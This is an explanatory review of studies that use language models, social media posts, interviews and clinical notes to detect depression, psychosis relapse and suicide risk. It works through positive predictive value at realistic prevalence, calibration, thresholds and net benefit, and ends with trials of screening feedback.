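The model flagged 71 percent of the relapse months and 63 percent of the healthy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the model's specificity of 0.38, the share of healthy months it did not flag, limits its clinical use.

The researchers also argue that some of the false alarms reflected real symptoms. Medical records were available for 20 of the 45 healthy months that the model flagged, and in 18 of them the patient had psychotic symptoms that did not lead to a hospital stay. This is a fair criticism of the labels, since readmission is a crude measure of relapse. But the researchers describe no similar check of the healthy months that the model did not flag. If these patients had symptoms in most months, finding them in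 18 of 20 flagged months would be unremarkable.

A later study by Birnbaum and others used Google searches, which people type without an audience in mind. According to the review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, the study included 42 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and reached an AUC of 0.71 for relapse months. That result is better than the Facebook one, but the sample was again very small.

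### Interviews with and without questions about symptoms

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five large language models on 555 interviews with American adults. The interviewers asked about topics such as the previous day, a recent stressful event and how the person had coped, but never directly about symptoms. In separate SCID interviews, clinicians identified depression in 81 people, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 125 and an anxiety disorder in 150.

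The highest accuracy for depression was 86 percent, from GPT-4.1 Mini. Since 85 percent of the participants did not have depression, a program that always answered "no" would have been 85 percent accurate. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4.1 Mini found only 23 of the 81 people with depression, a sensitivity of 28 percent. The published F1 implies that it also wrongly flagged about 17 people, which is a specificity of 96 percent. A small Llama model found 94 percent of the cases, but it wrongly flagged so many other people that its accuracy was 22 percent.

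The 2025 paper's abstract reports results for PTSD of "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall", but these figures come from two different models. The model with 89 percent accuracy found 29 percent of the cases, and the model that found 98 percent was 25 percent accurate.

A smaller model that the team trained on 80 percent of the interviews gave a more balanced result for depression. Its published scores are consistent with a test set of 100 people in which it identified 11 of the 14 people with depression and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 86.

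GPT-4.1 Mini's written explanations may help explain why it missed so many people. For anxiety and PTSD, the explanations for missed cases included more symptoms, on average, than those for cases it correctly identified. For anxiety, they also included more signs of coping, such as a supportive family or a steady job. A different prompt might therefore raise the model's sensitivity, though probably with more false alarms. The researchers note that the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The models tested were also small, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the results don't show the most that a model could detect from such interviews.

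Models do much better when the text already contains answers to questions about symptoms. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* (Weber, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings with clinicians' ratings on German interviews based on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), in which a clinician asks about sleep, appetite, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms and rates each from 0 to 6. Depending on the symptom, the model's ratings were within one point of the clinician's 79 to 88 percent of the time and exactly right 35 to 49 percent of the time. Always guessing 3 would be within one point 43 percent of the time if the ratings were spread evenly, so the model was clearly doing more than guessing. But the main results combine real interviews with artificial ones, which the team generated to fill gaps in the range of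 scores and which made up 61 of the 126. Artificial interviews may present symptoms more neatly than real ones.

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* supports the same explanation. This 2025 study estimated symptom severity from interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. The researchers suspect that transcripts mainly carry information about what the interviewer asked, and little about what a clinician would have to see, such as a patient's movements.

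In clinical notes, a psychiatrist has already interpreted what the patient said. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate the severity of depression from 1 to 7 in 77 notes from the Johns Hopkins health system. Three psychiatrists rated the same notes. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The psychiatrists agreed with one another at 0.77 to 0.78, and GPT-4o agreed with their average at 0.85. Only one of GPT-4o's ratings was off by two points or more.

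An average of three ratings is more reliable than any single one, so the 0.85 doesn't mean the model was better than a psychiatrist. Agreement was 0.72 for the shorter half of the notes and 0.92 for the longer half. More importantly, nobody in the study examined the patients. The result shows that GPT-4o can turn a psychiatrist's description into a score about as consistently as another psychiatrist can, but an error in the note would carry over into the score.

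| Study | Text | Reference standard | Main result | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 553 interviews about daily life and stress | SCID interview | 28% of depression cases found by GPT-4.1 Mini | No training on these interviews |
| Weber and colleagues | 65 real and 61 artificial symptom interviews | Clinicians' MADRS ratings | 79–88% of ratings within one point | Cross-validation |
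| Li, Zirikly and colleagues | 77 psychiatric notes | Three psychiatrists who read the same notes | Weighted kappa of 0.85 | New notes from the same health system |

Of the three tests, the one with GPT-4.1 Mini had the weakest result, but it comes closest to external validation because the model was not trained on data from that group of people.

Newer models have done well against clinicians, but so far on very few cases. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated 100 possible signs of illness more accurately than most of 108 early-career clinicians. The test used only three simulated interviews, so it doesn't show how well the models would assess a range of real patients.

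### What a short questionnaire achieves

Clinics can already screen patients for depression with a nine-item questionnaire. None of the studies above compared both a language-based model and a questionnaire with a clinical interview in the same patients, so the available comparisons between the two methods are indirect.

Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their Facebook model is about as accurate as screening surveys. They base this on a separate study, in which Noyes and colleagues compared two screening surveys with the insurance claims of 1,551 elderly adults. The surveys matched the claims about as well as the Facebook model matched medical records. But Noyes and colleagues were testing the accuracy of the claims, using the surveys as the standard. Eichstaedt and colleagues treated the claims as the standard instead, so a survey that correctly detected depression no doctor had recorded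 would count as wrong. The comparison shows that both methods predict doctors' records only moderately well, but not which is better at detecting depression.

When checked against clinical interviews, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity of 88 percent at a specificity of 85 percent. If the Facebook model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, its AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 37 percent at the same specificity. Errors in the medical records must account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

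The interviews about stress allow a fairer comparison with the PHQ-9, since researchers test the PHQ-9 against standards like the SCID. GPT-4.1 Mini had a sensitivity of 28 percent and a specificity of 96 percent, and the model trained on the interviews had about 79 and 62 percent. Neither model was nearly as accurate overall as the PHQ-9. This is unsurprising, because the PHQ-9 covers every symptom and the interviewers asked about none. The participants also differed from those in the PHQ-9 studies, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

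Short questions also seem to work at least as well for relapse. *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis* reports an AUC of 0.71 from one set of phone self-reports in the first week, and 0.83 from five sets over 30 days. These models predicted whether a patient would relapse within a year, whereas Birnbaum and colleagues tried to identify the month before a readmission, which may be harder. Even so, a clinic choosing between the two methods today has more reason to use the questions.

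### The case for text that people write anyway

Researchers mostly present their models as an addition to questionnaires. Their main argument is that a questionnaire only works if somebody hands it out and the patient fills it in. Li, Zirikly and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 20 percent of mental health providers routinely measure their patients' symptoms. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies in which general practitioners recognised only 47 percent of depression cases. Eichstaedt and colleagues add that a visit may last only 15 minutes, and suggest first using social media to decide who should complete a questionnaire or see a clinician.

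Birnbaum and colleagues point out that clinicians treating psychosis depend on frequent appointments and on patients and families reporting symptoms accurately. A patient who is becoming unwell may miss appointments or not recognise the symptoms. Many young people with psychosis use social media several times a day, so their posts could provide information about the weeks between visits.

This argument is weaker for screening than it looks, because a clinic needs a patient's consent before it analyses private posts or messages, and it could ask the nine questions in the same conversation. Text has a clearer advantage in monitoring, because a patient could agree once instead of filling in a questionnaire every week. But the evidence from social media is thinnest for monitoring, with a few dozen patients and one model that flagged most of the months when patients were healthy.

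Clinical notes avoid this difficulty because clinicians write them anyway. A health system could use a model to estimate from the notes how severe its patients' depression was at each visit, even if nobody had recorded a score. Researchers could then compare treatments across thousands of patients, where an occasional one-point error would matter less than in a decision about one person. This approach would not help people who have never seen a clinician.

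### Who took part

All the social media studies depended on volunteers. Emergency department staff approached 11,224 patients, of whom 2,903 agreed to share their data and 1,175 logged in to Facebook and provided it. Eichstaedt and colleagues therefore drew their sample from a pool of about one in ten of those approached. Of the 176 people in that pool with a depression code and any Facebook text, 49 had written nothing before the code first appeared, so no model could have given an early warning for them.

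The psychosis studies come from a small group of clinics. Birnbaum and colleagues recruited for both the relapse study and the study of first hospital stays between March 2016 and December 2018, mainly through the same early treatment programme in New York. Some patients probably took part in both, so the results of one study don't independently confirm those of the other. Birnbaum also co-wrote Ernala and colleagues' study of clinic patients. No team that trained a model on patients' social media tested it at a hospital that hadn't contributed training data.

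The data were also retrospective, as participants had written their posts and messages before they knew that a researcher would analyse them. Patients who know that a program checks their posts for signs of relapse might write less or avoid the subject, particularly if they fear a return to hospital. The researchers recognise this and call for studies that follow patients forward in time.

Other teams can't easily repeat these studies because patients' messages and records are too private to publish. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* reviewed 45 collections of text from outside social media. Of these, 33 covered depression and only five covered schizophrenia or first-episode psychosis. None of the publicly available English collections came from a clinic.

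### Online text compared with text from care

The evidence is stronger for models that use text produced in care, but their task is easier. A clinician had already asked about the illness in the notes and symptom interviews, and the model had to convert the answers into a score. When a model uses posts and messages written for other people, it has to infer an illness that the writer may never mention.

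The interviews about stress help separate these two differences. They were long, private conversations with a trained interviewer, yet the models detected depression in them about as well as Eichstaedt and colleagues' model did from Facebook. For a yes-or-no output, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 0.62 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.70 for the model trained on the interviews. Whether somebody has asked about symptoms therefore seems to matter more than whether the words come from a research interview or a website.

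A clinic that already has detailed psychiatric notes could reasonably start by testing a model that rates severity from them, checking its ratings against a psychiatrist's direct assessment of the same patients. For people outside care, there is evidence of a modest signal in online text, with an AUC of about 0.7 in volunteers who post a lot. That is enough to justify a larger study in which every participant also completes a PHQ-9 and a clinical interview, so that researchers can measure what the text adds to the PHQ-9.

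## What error rates mean at real prevalence

The fourth premise is that a model's error rates are acceptable at real prevalence, meaning the share of ill people among those it would actually assess. Suppose the larger study succeeds and produces a model with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, which would be much better than the social media models in the clinical studies. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88.) The same model can meet the premise in one place and fail it in another.

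### From sensitivity and specificity to positive predictive value

To derive positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, take a group in which a share p is ill. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p of the group, and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Therefore

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

For a million users and a model with 80 percent on both measures, this gives:

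| Share of users who are ill | Ill people flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 180,000 | 31% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 196,000 | 7.5% |

At 2 percent prevalence, 980,000 people do not have the illness, and the model wrongly flags a fifth of them. Those 196,000 false positives are nearly ten times the number of people who are ill. The model also misses 4,000 of the 20,000 people who are ill. Its accuracy is 80 percent in all three rows, so readers cannot see this problem from accuracy alone.

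The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance of illness is odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or 4 for this model. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or 31 percent. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate the likelihood ratios needed for a rare outcome. Raising a 1 percent chance to 10 percent takes a ratio of 11. Raising it to 50 percent takes a ratio of 99, which at a sensitivity of 80 percent means a specificity above 99 percent. They consider ratios of that size unrealistic, and larger datasets alone won't produce them.

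Questionnaires have the same problem. At 10 percent prevalence, the PHQ-9's sensitivity of 88 percent and specificity of 85 percent give a PPV of about 39 percent, so most people above the cut-off would not have major depression. Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook model, with an estimated sensitivity of 37 percent at the same specificity, would have a PPV of about 22 percent.

### Why research datasets contain so many cases

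Researchers have good reason to use samples with a higher proportion of ill people than the population has. If an illness affects 2 percent of people, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 who have it, too few to train most models. So researchers usually gather the ill group first and then decide how many controls to add.

The share of depressed users varies widely between datasets. Among the three that Li and colleagues used, it is 11 percent in the eRisk 2025 data, 16 percent in SWDD, and 49 percent (1,218 of 2,491) in the Twitter dataset. *LMILAtt* (2025) tested a depression model on 5,000 depressed and 5,000 normal users chosen from a larger collection of users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. By comparison, about 7 percent of American adults had a major depressive episode in 2014. The relevant share for screening is lower still, because screening is meant to find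 people who don't already know they are depressed.

An even split is also common in research on suicide and self-harm. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn that this design may explain the high PPVs in some studies. Their review includes a 2019 British study by Bittar, which used patients' medical records and natural language processing to identify those treated for self-harm. A second example is *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026). Its language model, which worked on English translations of the calls, found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 6 of 42 others. The last column of the table shows what the PPV would be if 5 percent of the people or calls were cases and nothing else changed.

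| Model | Share of cases in test data | PPV there | PPV at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed users in SWDD (Li and colleagues) | 16% | about 70% | about 40% |
| Patients treated for self-harm (Bittar) | 20% | 61% | 25% |
| High-risk helpline calls | 30% | 73% | 25% |

On a real crisis helpline, the share of high-risk calls may well be above 5 percent, so a manager would have to measure it before using the published positive predictive value (PPV). The helpline figures are also rough, since classifying one high-risk call differently would change the sensitivity by over five percentage points.

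The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision at every level of recall. Like F1, it rises with the share of cases. *Multidimensional Suicide Risk Assessment with Machine Learning using Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that all of its models scored higher on both measures in an age-matched group. The researchers built that group partly to reduce the imbalance between cases and controls, so some of the gain probably came from the higher share of cases rather than from any improvement in telling cases from controls.

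### Correcting a predicted probability

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a dataset with an unrealistic share of cases distorts these probabilities too. Even if the model ranks patients well, it is then badly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

Suppose a team trained a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and it gives a certain kind of message an 80 percent probability of coming from someone who is ill. Because the groups were the same size, such messages must have been four times as common in the ill group. Say 4 in 100 ill people wrote one, and 1 in 100 healthy people. A clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Four of the ill patients and nine of the healthy ones would write such a message, so the correct probability is 4 in 13, or 31 percent. The general formula is

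corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of illness in the clinic / odds of illness in the training data).

Here that is 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 0.44, which is again 31 percent.

The correction assumes that ill people in the clinic write like ill people in the training data, and that healthy people do too. Clinic patients without depression may write more about pain and poor sleep than healthy forum users do. If 2 in 100 of them wrote such a message instead of 1 in 100, the true probability would be 4 in 22, or 18 percent, so the corrected figure of 31 percent would still be much too high. A clinic can discover this only by checking the model's probabilities against its own patients' diagnoses.

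*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) did this kind of check on OxSATS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. The tool uses 11 facts about a patient, such as age and previous self-harm, and was developed on Swedish data. The team applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after self-harm. It predicted about 186 suicides within a year, but 106 occurred. Suicide was rarer than in the Swedish data (0.7 percent against 1.0 percent), and the English records lacked one of the 11 facts, the use of psychiatric medication. After the team adjusted the formula, the predicted number of deaths matched the observed number, as would be expected if they fitted the adjustment to the same patients, which they appear to have done. The tool still ranked patients by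 risk fairly well, with a C-index of 0.73 compared with 0.77 in Sweden.

Few researchers check calibration. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that the developers had assessed calibration for only 15. For 41 models, the developers had artificially raised the share of cases in the training data, for example by duplicating cases or dropping controls. They corrected the probabilities afterwards for only one of the 41.

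### Choosing a threshold

A clinic with well-calibrated probabilities still has to choose the probability at which it will act. Suppose it refers anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of depression for an assessment. Among people at exactly 20 percent, one in five has depression, so the clinic will accept four unnecessary referrals to find one person who has it. A false alarm therefore counts a quarter as much as a correct referral, which equals the threshold odds, 0.2 / 0.8.

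Net benefit uses these odds to put correct referrals and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × threshold odds.

At 10 percent prevalence, the model with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity has 0.08 true positives and 0.18 false positives per person. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.035, equivalent to finding 3.5 ill people per 100 patients with no false alarms. Referring everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125, which is worse than referring nobody.

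The best policy changes with the threshold. For simplicity, the table assumes the model flags the same people at every threshold, although a clinic could also change the model's cut-off.

| Threshold | Net benefit of the model | Of referring everyone | Of referring nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.035 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.040 | −0.500 | 0 |

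Using the model is the best choice if the clinic's threshold, the chance of illness at which it would refer a patient, is between 2.7 and 31 percent. The lower limit is the share of unflagged patients who are ill, and the upper limit is the share of flagged patients who are. A clinic with a lower threshold should refer every patient, so it doesn't need the model. For a clinic with a higher threshold, a flag isn't enough to justify a referral. At 2 percent prevalence, the useful range falls to 0.5 to 7.5 percent, so a clinic with a threshold of 20 percent would do better to ignore the model.

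*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* applies this method to people prescribed medication for opioid dependence, using a model that predicted self-harm or suicide within 30 days. Up to a risk threshold of 0.06 percent, the model did about as well as screening everyone, and above that it did better. A threshold of 0.06 percent means being willing to screen nearly 1,700 people to find one who will harm themselves in the next month.

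Researchers often choose a cut-off by a statistical rule instead. *Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation* used Youden's rule, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, in a study of students at a university counselling service. The resulting cut-off of 13 percent had a sensitivity of about 70 percent and a specificity of about 64 percent. The researchers present it only as a reference value, which is sensible because Youden's rule amounts to maximizing net benefit with the threshold set equal to the prevalence, regardless of whether flagged students are given a leaflet or admitted to hospital.

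### The case of suicide prediction

Researchers have argued most about low predictive values in suicide prediction. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies with 64 models and more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 80 percent, but for death by suicide most had a PPV of 1 percent or less. The review concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical use. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 34 of 35 predictions of suicide would be false alarms. Most of these models use health records and other administrative data, not what people write, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

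The review by Spittal and colleagues has newer estimates, from 53 studies published up to 2025. For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45 percent, the specificity 95 percent and the PPV 6 percent. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the PPV was 16 to 17 percent. These figures look better than those from 2019, but the 6 percent assumes that 0.7 percent of people die by suicide within a year, which is far above the rate in the general population. The team also rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. They calculated the PPV of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, for several groups:

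| Outcome within a year | People affected | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the last figure is optimistic for crisis work, where staff need to know who is in danger this week or this month. About 6.5 percent of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1 percent within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, twice that of the pooled models, the PPV would be 58 percent over the year and 30 percent over the four weeks.

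Changing the cut-off doesn't help much. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2023), in *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, tried five cut-offs on 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. A strict cut-off flagged 387 patients, including 12 of the 52. A loose one found 47 of the 52 but flagged more than half of all patients. The PPV was between 1 and 3 percent at every cut-off.

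*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* summarizes critics' two main concerns: false alarms may expose many people who would never die by suicide to intrusion or coercion, and clinicians may be falsely reassured about patients the model doesn't flag. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that people labelled "high-risk" may no longer be in acute distress and may be harmed in the mental health system.

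Defenders of the models accept that the values are low but deny that this rules out using them. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low PPV may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits, such as preventing self-harm. Among outpatients with a psychotic disorder who report thoughts of death or self-harm "nearly every day" on the PHQ-9, about 3.5 percent attempt suicide within 90 days. *Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation as a Predictor of Suicidal Behavior*, a reply to critics, argues that this risk is high enough to justify asking more questions. Doctors already act on low probabilities in other areas. For example, US guidelines recommend tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, for women with a risk above 3 percent over five years.

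*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculates the lowest PPV at which an intervention is still worth its cost. It compares regular contact with patients, at $96 per patient per year, and cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088.

| Response | PPV needed for suicide attempts | PPV needed for suicide deaths |
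|---|---|---|
| Regular contact | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Some existing models exceed these values. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4 percent of the mental health patients with the top 5 percent of risk scores attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26 percent died by suicide. These patients have a higher average risk than the primary care patients Ross and colleagues modelled. A programme can also be cost-effective and have only a small effect. Ross and colleagues expect that using a model with 25 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would lower the yearly suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 if the patients it flags receive regular contact, and to 13.7 if they receive therapy.

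A low PPV matters less when the response is cheap and harmless, but a clinic may be able to offer such a response to everyone, which weakens the case for using a model. Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs assessment and proper aftercare for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm. This is the policy of referring everyone, which has the highest net benefit at low thresholds. At the other extreme, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* rules out basing coercive measures, such as involuntary psychiatric holds, on models with a low PPV. A model is most useful for responses in between, such as a course of therapy that a health system can't offer to every patient but that does little harm to people who don't need it. In *Suicide prediction models*, Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019) recommend judging each tool by its net benefit for a specific clinical decision. They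 found that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good.

Better data may improve these error rates. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) reports on more than 600 high-risk adults and adolescents who had recently received hospital treatment and answered short phone surveys up to six times a day. The model predicted 75 percent of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. That figure is the model's sensitivity, which doesn't show how many of its alerts would be correct. If 1 percent of patient-weeks included an attempt and the model flagged 10 percent of the weeks without one, about 7 percent of its alerts would be correct. That might be accurate enough to justify a phone call from a nurse who already knows the patient.

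### When the cases are milder

In practice, sensitivity and specificity change along with prevalence, though the calculations so far have held them fixed. They change because a model finds severe cases more easily than mild ones. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of people with severe depression and 50 percent of people with mild depression. In a study where three quarters of the ill group have severe depression, its sensitivity is 80 percent. In a general practice where only a quarter of the ill group have severe depression, it is 60 percent.

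Specificity depends on the makeup of the healthy group in the same way. Say the model wrongly flags 15 percent of people who feel fine and 40 percent of those who are grieving or in pain but not depressed. Specificity is 80 percent if a fifth of the healthy group is in distress, but 72.5 percent if half is. With both changes, the PPV at 10 percent prevalence falls from 31 percent to about 20 percent. The prevalence correction can't fix this, because it assumes that the makeup of the two groups stays the same.

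Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media data when they tested six depression models on 360 depressed users and 1,800 controls. The models did better on users who disclosed a diagnosis or described lasting symptoms than on those with only sparse evidence of depression in their posts. An early screening tool would probably be used on many people in this sparse-evidence group, although sparse evidence isn't the same as mild illness.

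In Spittal and colleagues' review, the models for self-harm had a pooled sensitivity of 82 percent in case-control studies, where researchers choose the two groups separately, but only 46 percent in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. Different cut-offs may explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also lower in the cohort studies (0.80, against 0.93). The groups in the case-control studies were probably easier to tell apart. One study, for instance, compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls, which left out the troubled patients whom emergency department staff find hardest to judge.

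### Models that may decline to answer

Developers can make a model look more accurate by letting it abstain, which means giving no result for people whose classification is uncertain. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people are ill. One version of the model classifies everyone, while a second uses the same scores but abstains on the 400 least certain cases, 45 of whom are ill.

| | Classifies everyone | May abstain |
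|---|---|---|
| People who get a result | 1,000 | 600 |
| Accuracy among them | 80% | 92% |
| PPV | 31% | 54% |
| Sensitivity among them | 80% | 96% |
| Share of all 100 ill people flagged | 80% | 53% |

Every measure of performance improves except the last, which matters most to the people who are ill. A very high cut-off has a similar effect. *Tutorial on Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Mental Illness* (2025) warns that a model can reach artificially high precision by flagging very few people while missing many cases.

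Abstaining can still be the right choice, since an answer no better than chance may be worse than none. If a clinician sees all 400 people without a result, the second version may be safer than the first, but the clinic must pay for those 400 assessments as well as follow-up for the 98 people flagged. If nobody sees them, 45 ill people go without an assessment and the published sensitivity is still 96 percent. Developers should therefore report how often the model abstains, as one proposal to the US regulator would require, and how many of the people without a result turned out to be ill.

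Missing data can leave people unassessed in the same way. The surveys in the Harvard study were optional, and nearly 500 of the more than 600 participants completed at least one in full. Patients may stop answering because they feel better or because they are in crisis, so a clinic using such a system would need a rule for when to contact someone who has stopped responding.

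## Whether acting on a prediction helps patients

The fifth premise is that acting on a model's output leaves people better off than doing without it, which researchers call clinical utility. Clinical utility depends on what happens to patients after the prediction, so even an accurate model can be useless, for example if everyone it flags is already in treatment. A net benefit calculation doesn't establish clinical utility, because it assumes that a correct referral has some benefit.

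### From a correct flag to a recovery

A correct flag helps a patient only if it gives someone new information and leads to action that works. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have depression, a model with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 80 people. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force, cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. Suppose, then, that 40 of the 80 flags are new to the clinic. If half of those 40 patients start treatment, and one in five of those treated recovers because of it, the 80 correct flags lead to four extra recoveries. The clinic would also have to assess the 180 people whom the model wrongly flagged.

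The last two fractions are invented, but any real clinic loses people at each step. The evidence is strongest for the last step. The USPSTF's review covers hundreds of trials in which psychotherapy or antidepressants reduced symptoms, although the effect of psychotherapy was smaller in primary care. Most of these trials weren't limited to people found by screening, who may be less ill and so have less to gain. The first step is a particular problem for language-based models, because a model trained on people who disclose a diagnosis will tend to find others who have already been diagnosed.

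### A trial of telling people their result

*The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two steps directly. In this online study, 4,878 adults in Germany completed the PHQ-9 questionnaire. The team randomly assigned 1,178 people who scored at least 10 and had no current diagnosis of depression to three groups. The first group received no feedback. The second received their result, advice to see a professional and brief information about treatment. The third received the same information tailored to each person's symptoms, preferences, health insurance and place of residence.

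| Group | People followed up at six months | Average fall in PHQ-9 score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 325 | 3.4 (2.9–4.0) |
| Standard feedback | 319 | 3.5 (3.0–4.0) |
| Tailored feedback | 321 | 3.7 (3.2–4.3) |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). Given the intervals, tailored feedback seems unlikely to lower scores by much more than one point on the 27-point scale. People who received feedback were also no more likely to seek help or start treatment.

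Scores fell by 3.7 points over six months in the group given tailored feedback, but they fell almost as much in the group given none, probably because many people joined the study during a bad period that then passed. A trial needs this comparison because a company that gave everyone tailored feedback might otherwise credit its product for the improvement.

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the trial, offers some clues about why the feedback failed. Of the participants offered feedback, 95 percent looked at it, and a third of those clicked on at least one link or pop-up. But the result was hardly news to most participants, since before seeing it 41 percent already thought they had depression and another 46 percent thought they might.

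Some features of the trial may have hidden a small benefit. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, which may itself make people think about their symptoms. Anyone who reported frequent suicidal thoughts, including people in the no-feedback group, saw advice to seek help urgently. The team also advertised the study as about stress and well-being, and people who look for a depression test themselves might be more willing to act on its result.

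Even so, DISCOVER gives reason to doubt that the depression-warning application De Choudhury and colleagues imagined in 2013 would help its users, since it would have given them much the same feedback. The PHQ-9 is also more accurate than the social media models tested on clinical labels so far, and a better model wouldn't help if people didn't act on its output. The application might still reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and the result could surprise them more.

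Feedback may work better when a doctor is involved. An earlier trial, DEPSCREEN-INFO, screened heart patients before an appointment or during a hospital stay. *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology* explains that doctors received positive results in both groups, but only one group of patients also received written feedback, an information sheet on treatment and the contact details of a local clinic. According to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*, patients who received this feedback had less severe depression after six months. This is a single trial in heart patients, so the result may not hold for other people.

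### Why the US and Canada disagree about screening

Guideline bodies have studied whether screening with questionnaires helps patients, and they disagree. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression. In *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cut-off score. Neither recommendation covers people with recognised symptoms, whom a doctor would question further anyway.

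The US recommendation relies on 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Eight of them measured whether participants had depression or marked symptoms after about six months, and the odds were 40 percent lower in the screened groups. If 20 percent of the comparison group were depressed, about 13 percent of the screened group would be. However, average symptom scores did not differ significantly, and most of the programmes included extra care, such as a care manager who followed up with patients.

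The Canadians object mainly to the extra care. Their guideline paper, *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025), explains that both groups in a trial must have access to the same treatment. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether patients improved because of the screening or the care. Only three trials, with 3,804 participants, met this condition. They involved American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis, and mothers in Hong Kong two months after giving birth. The American trial found that screening probably makes little or no difference, and the evidence from the other two was very uncertain.

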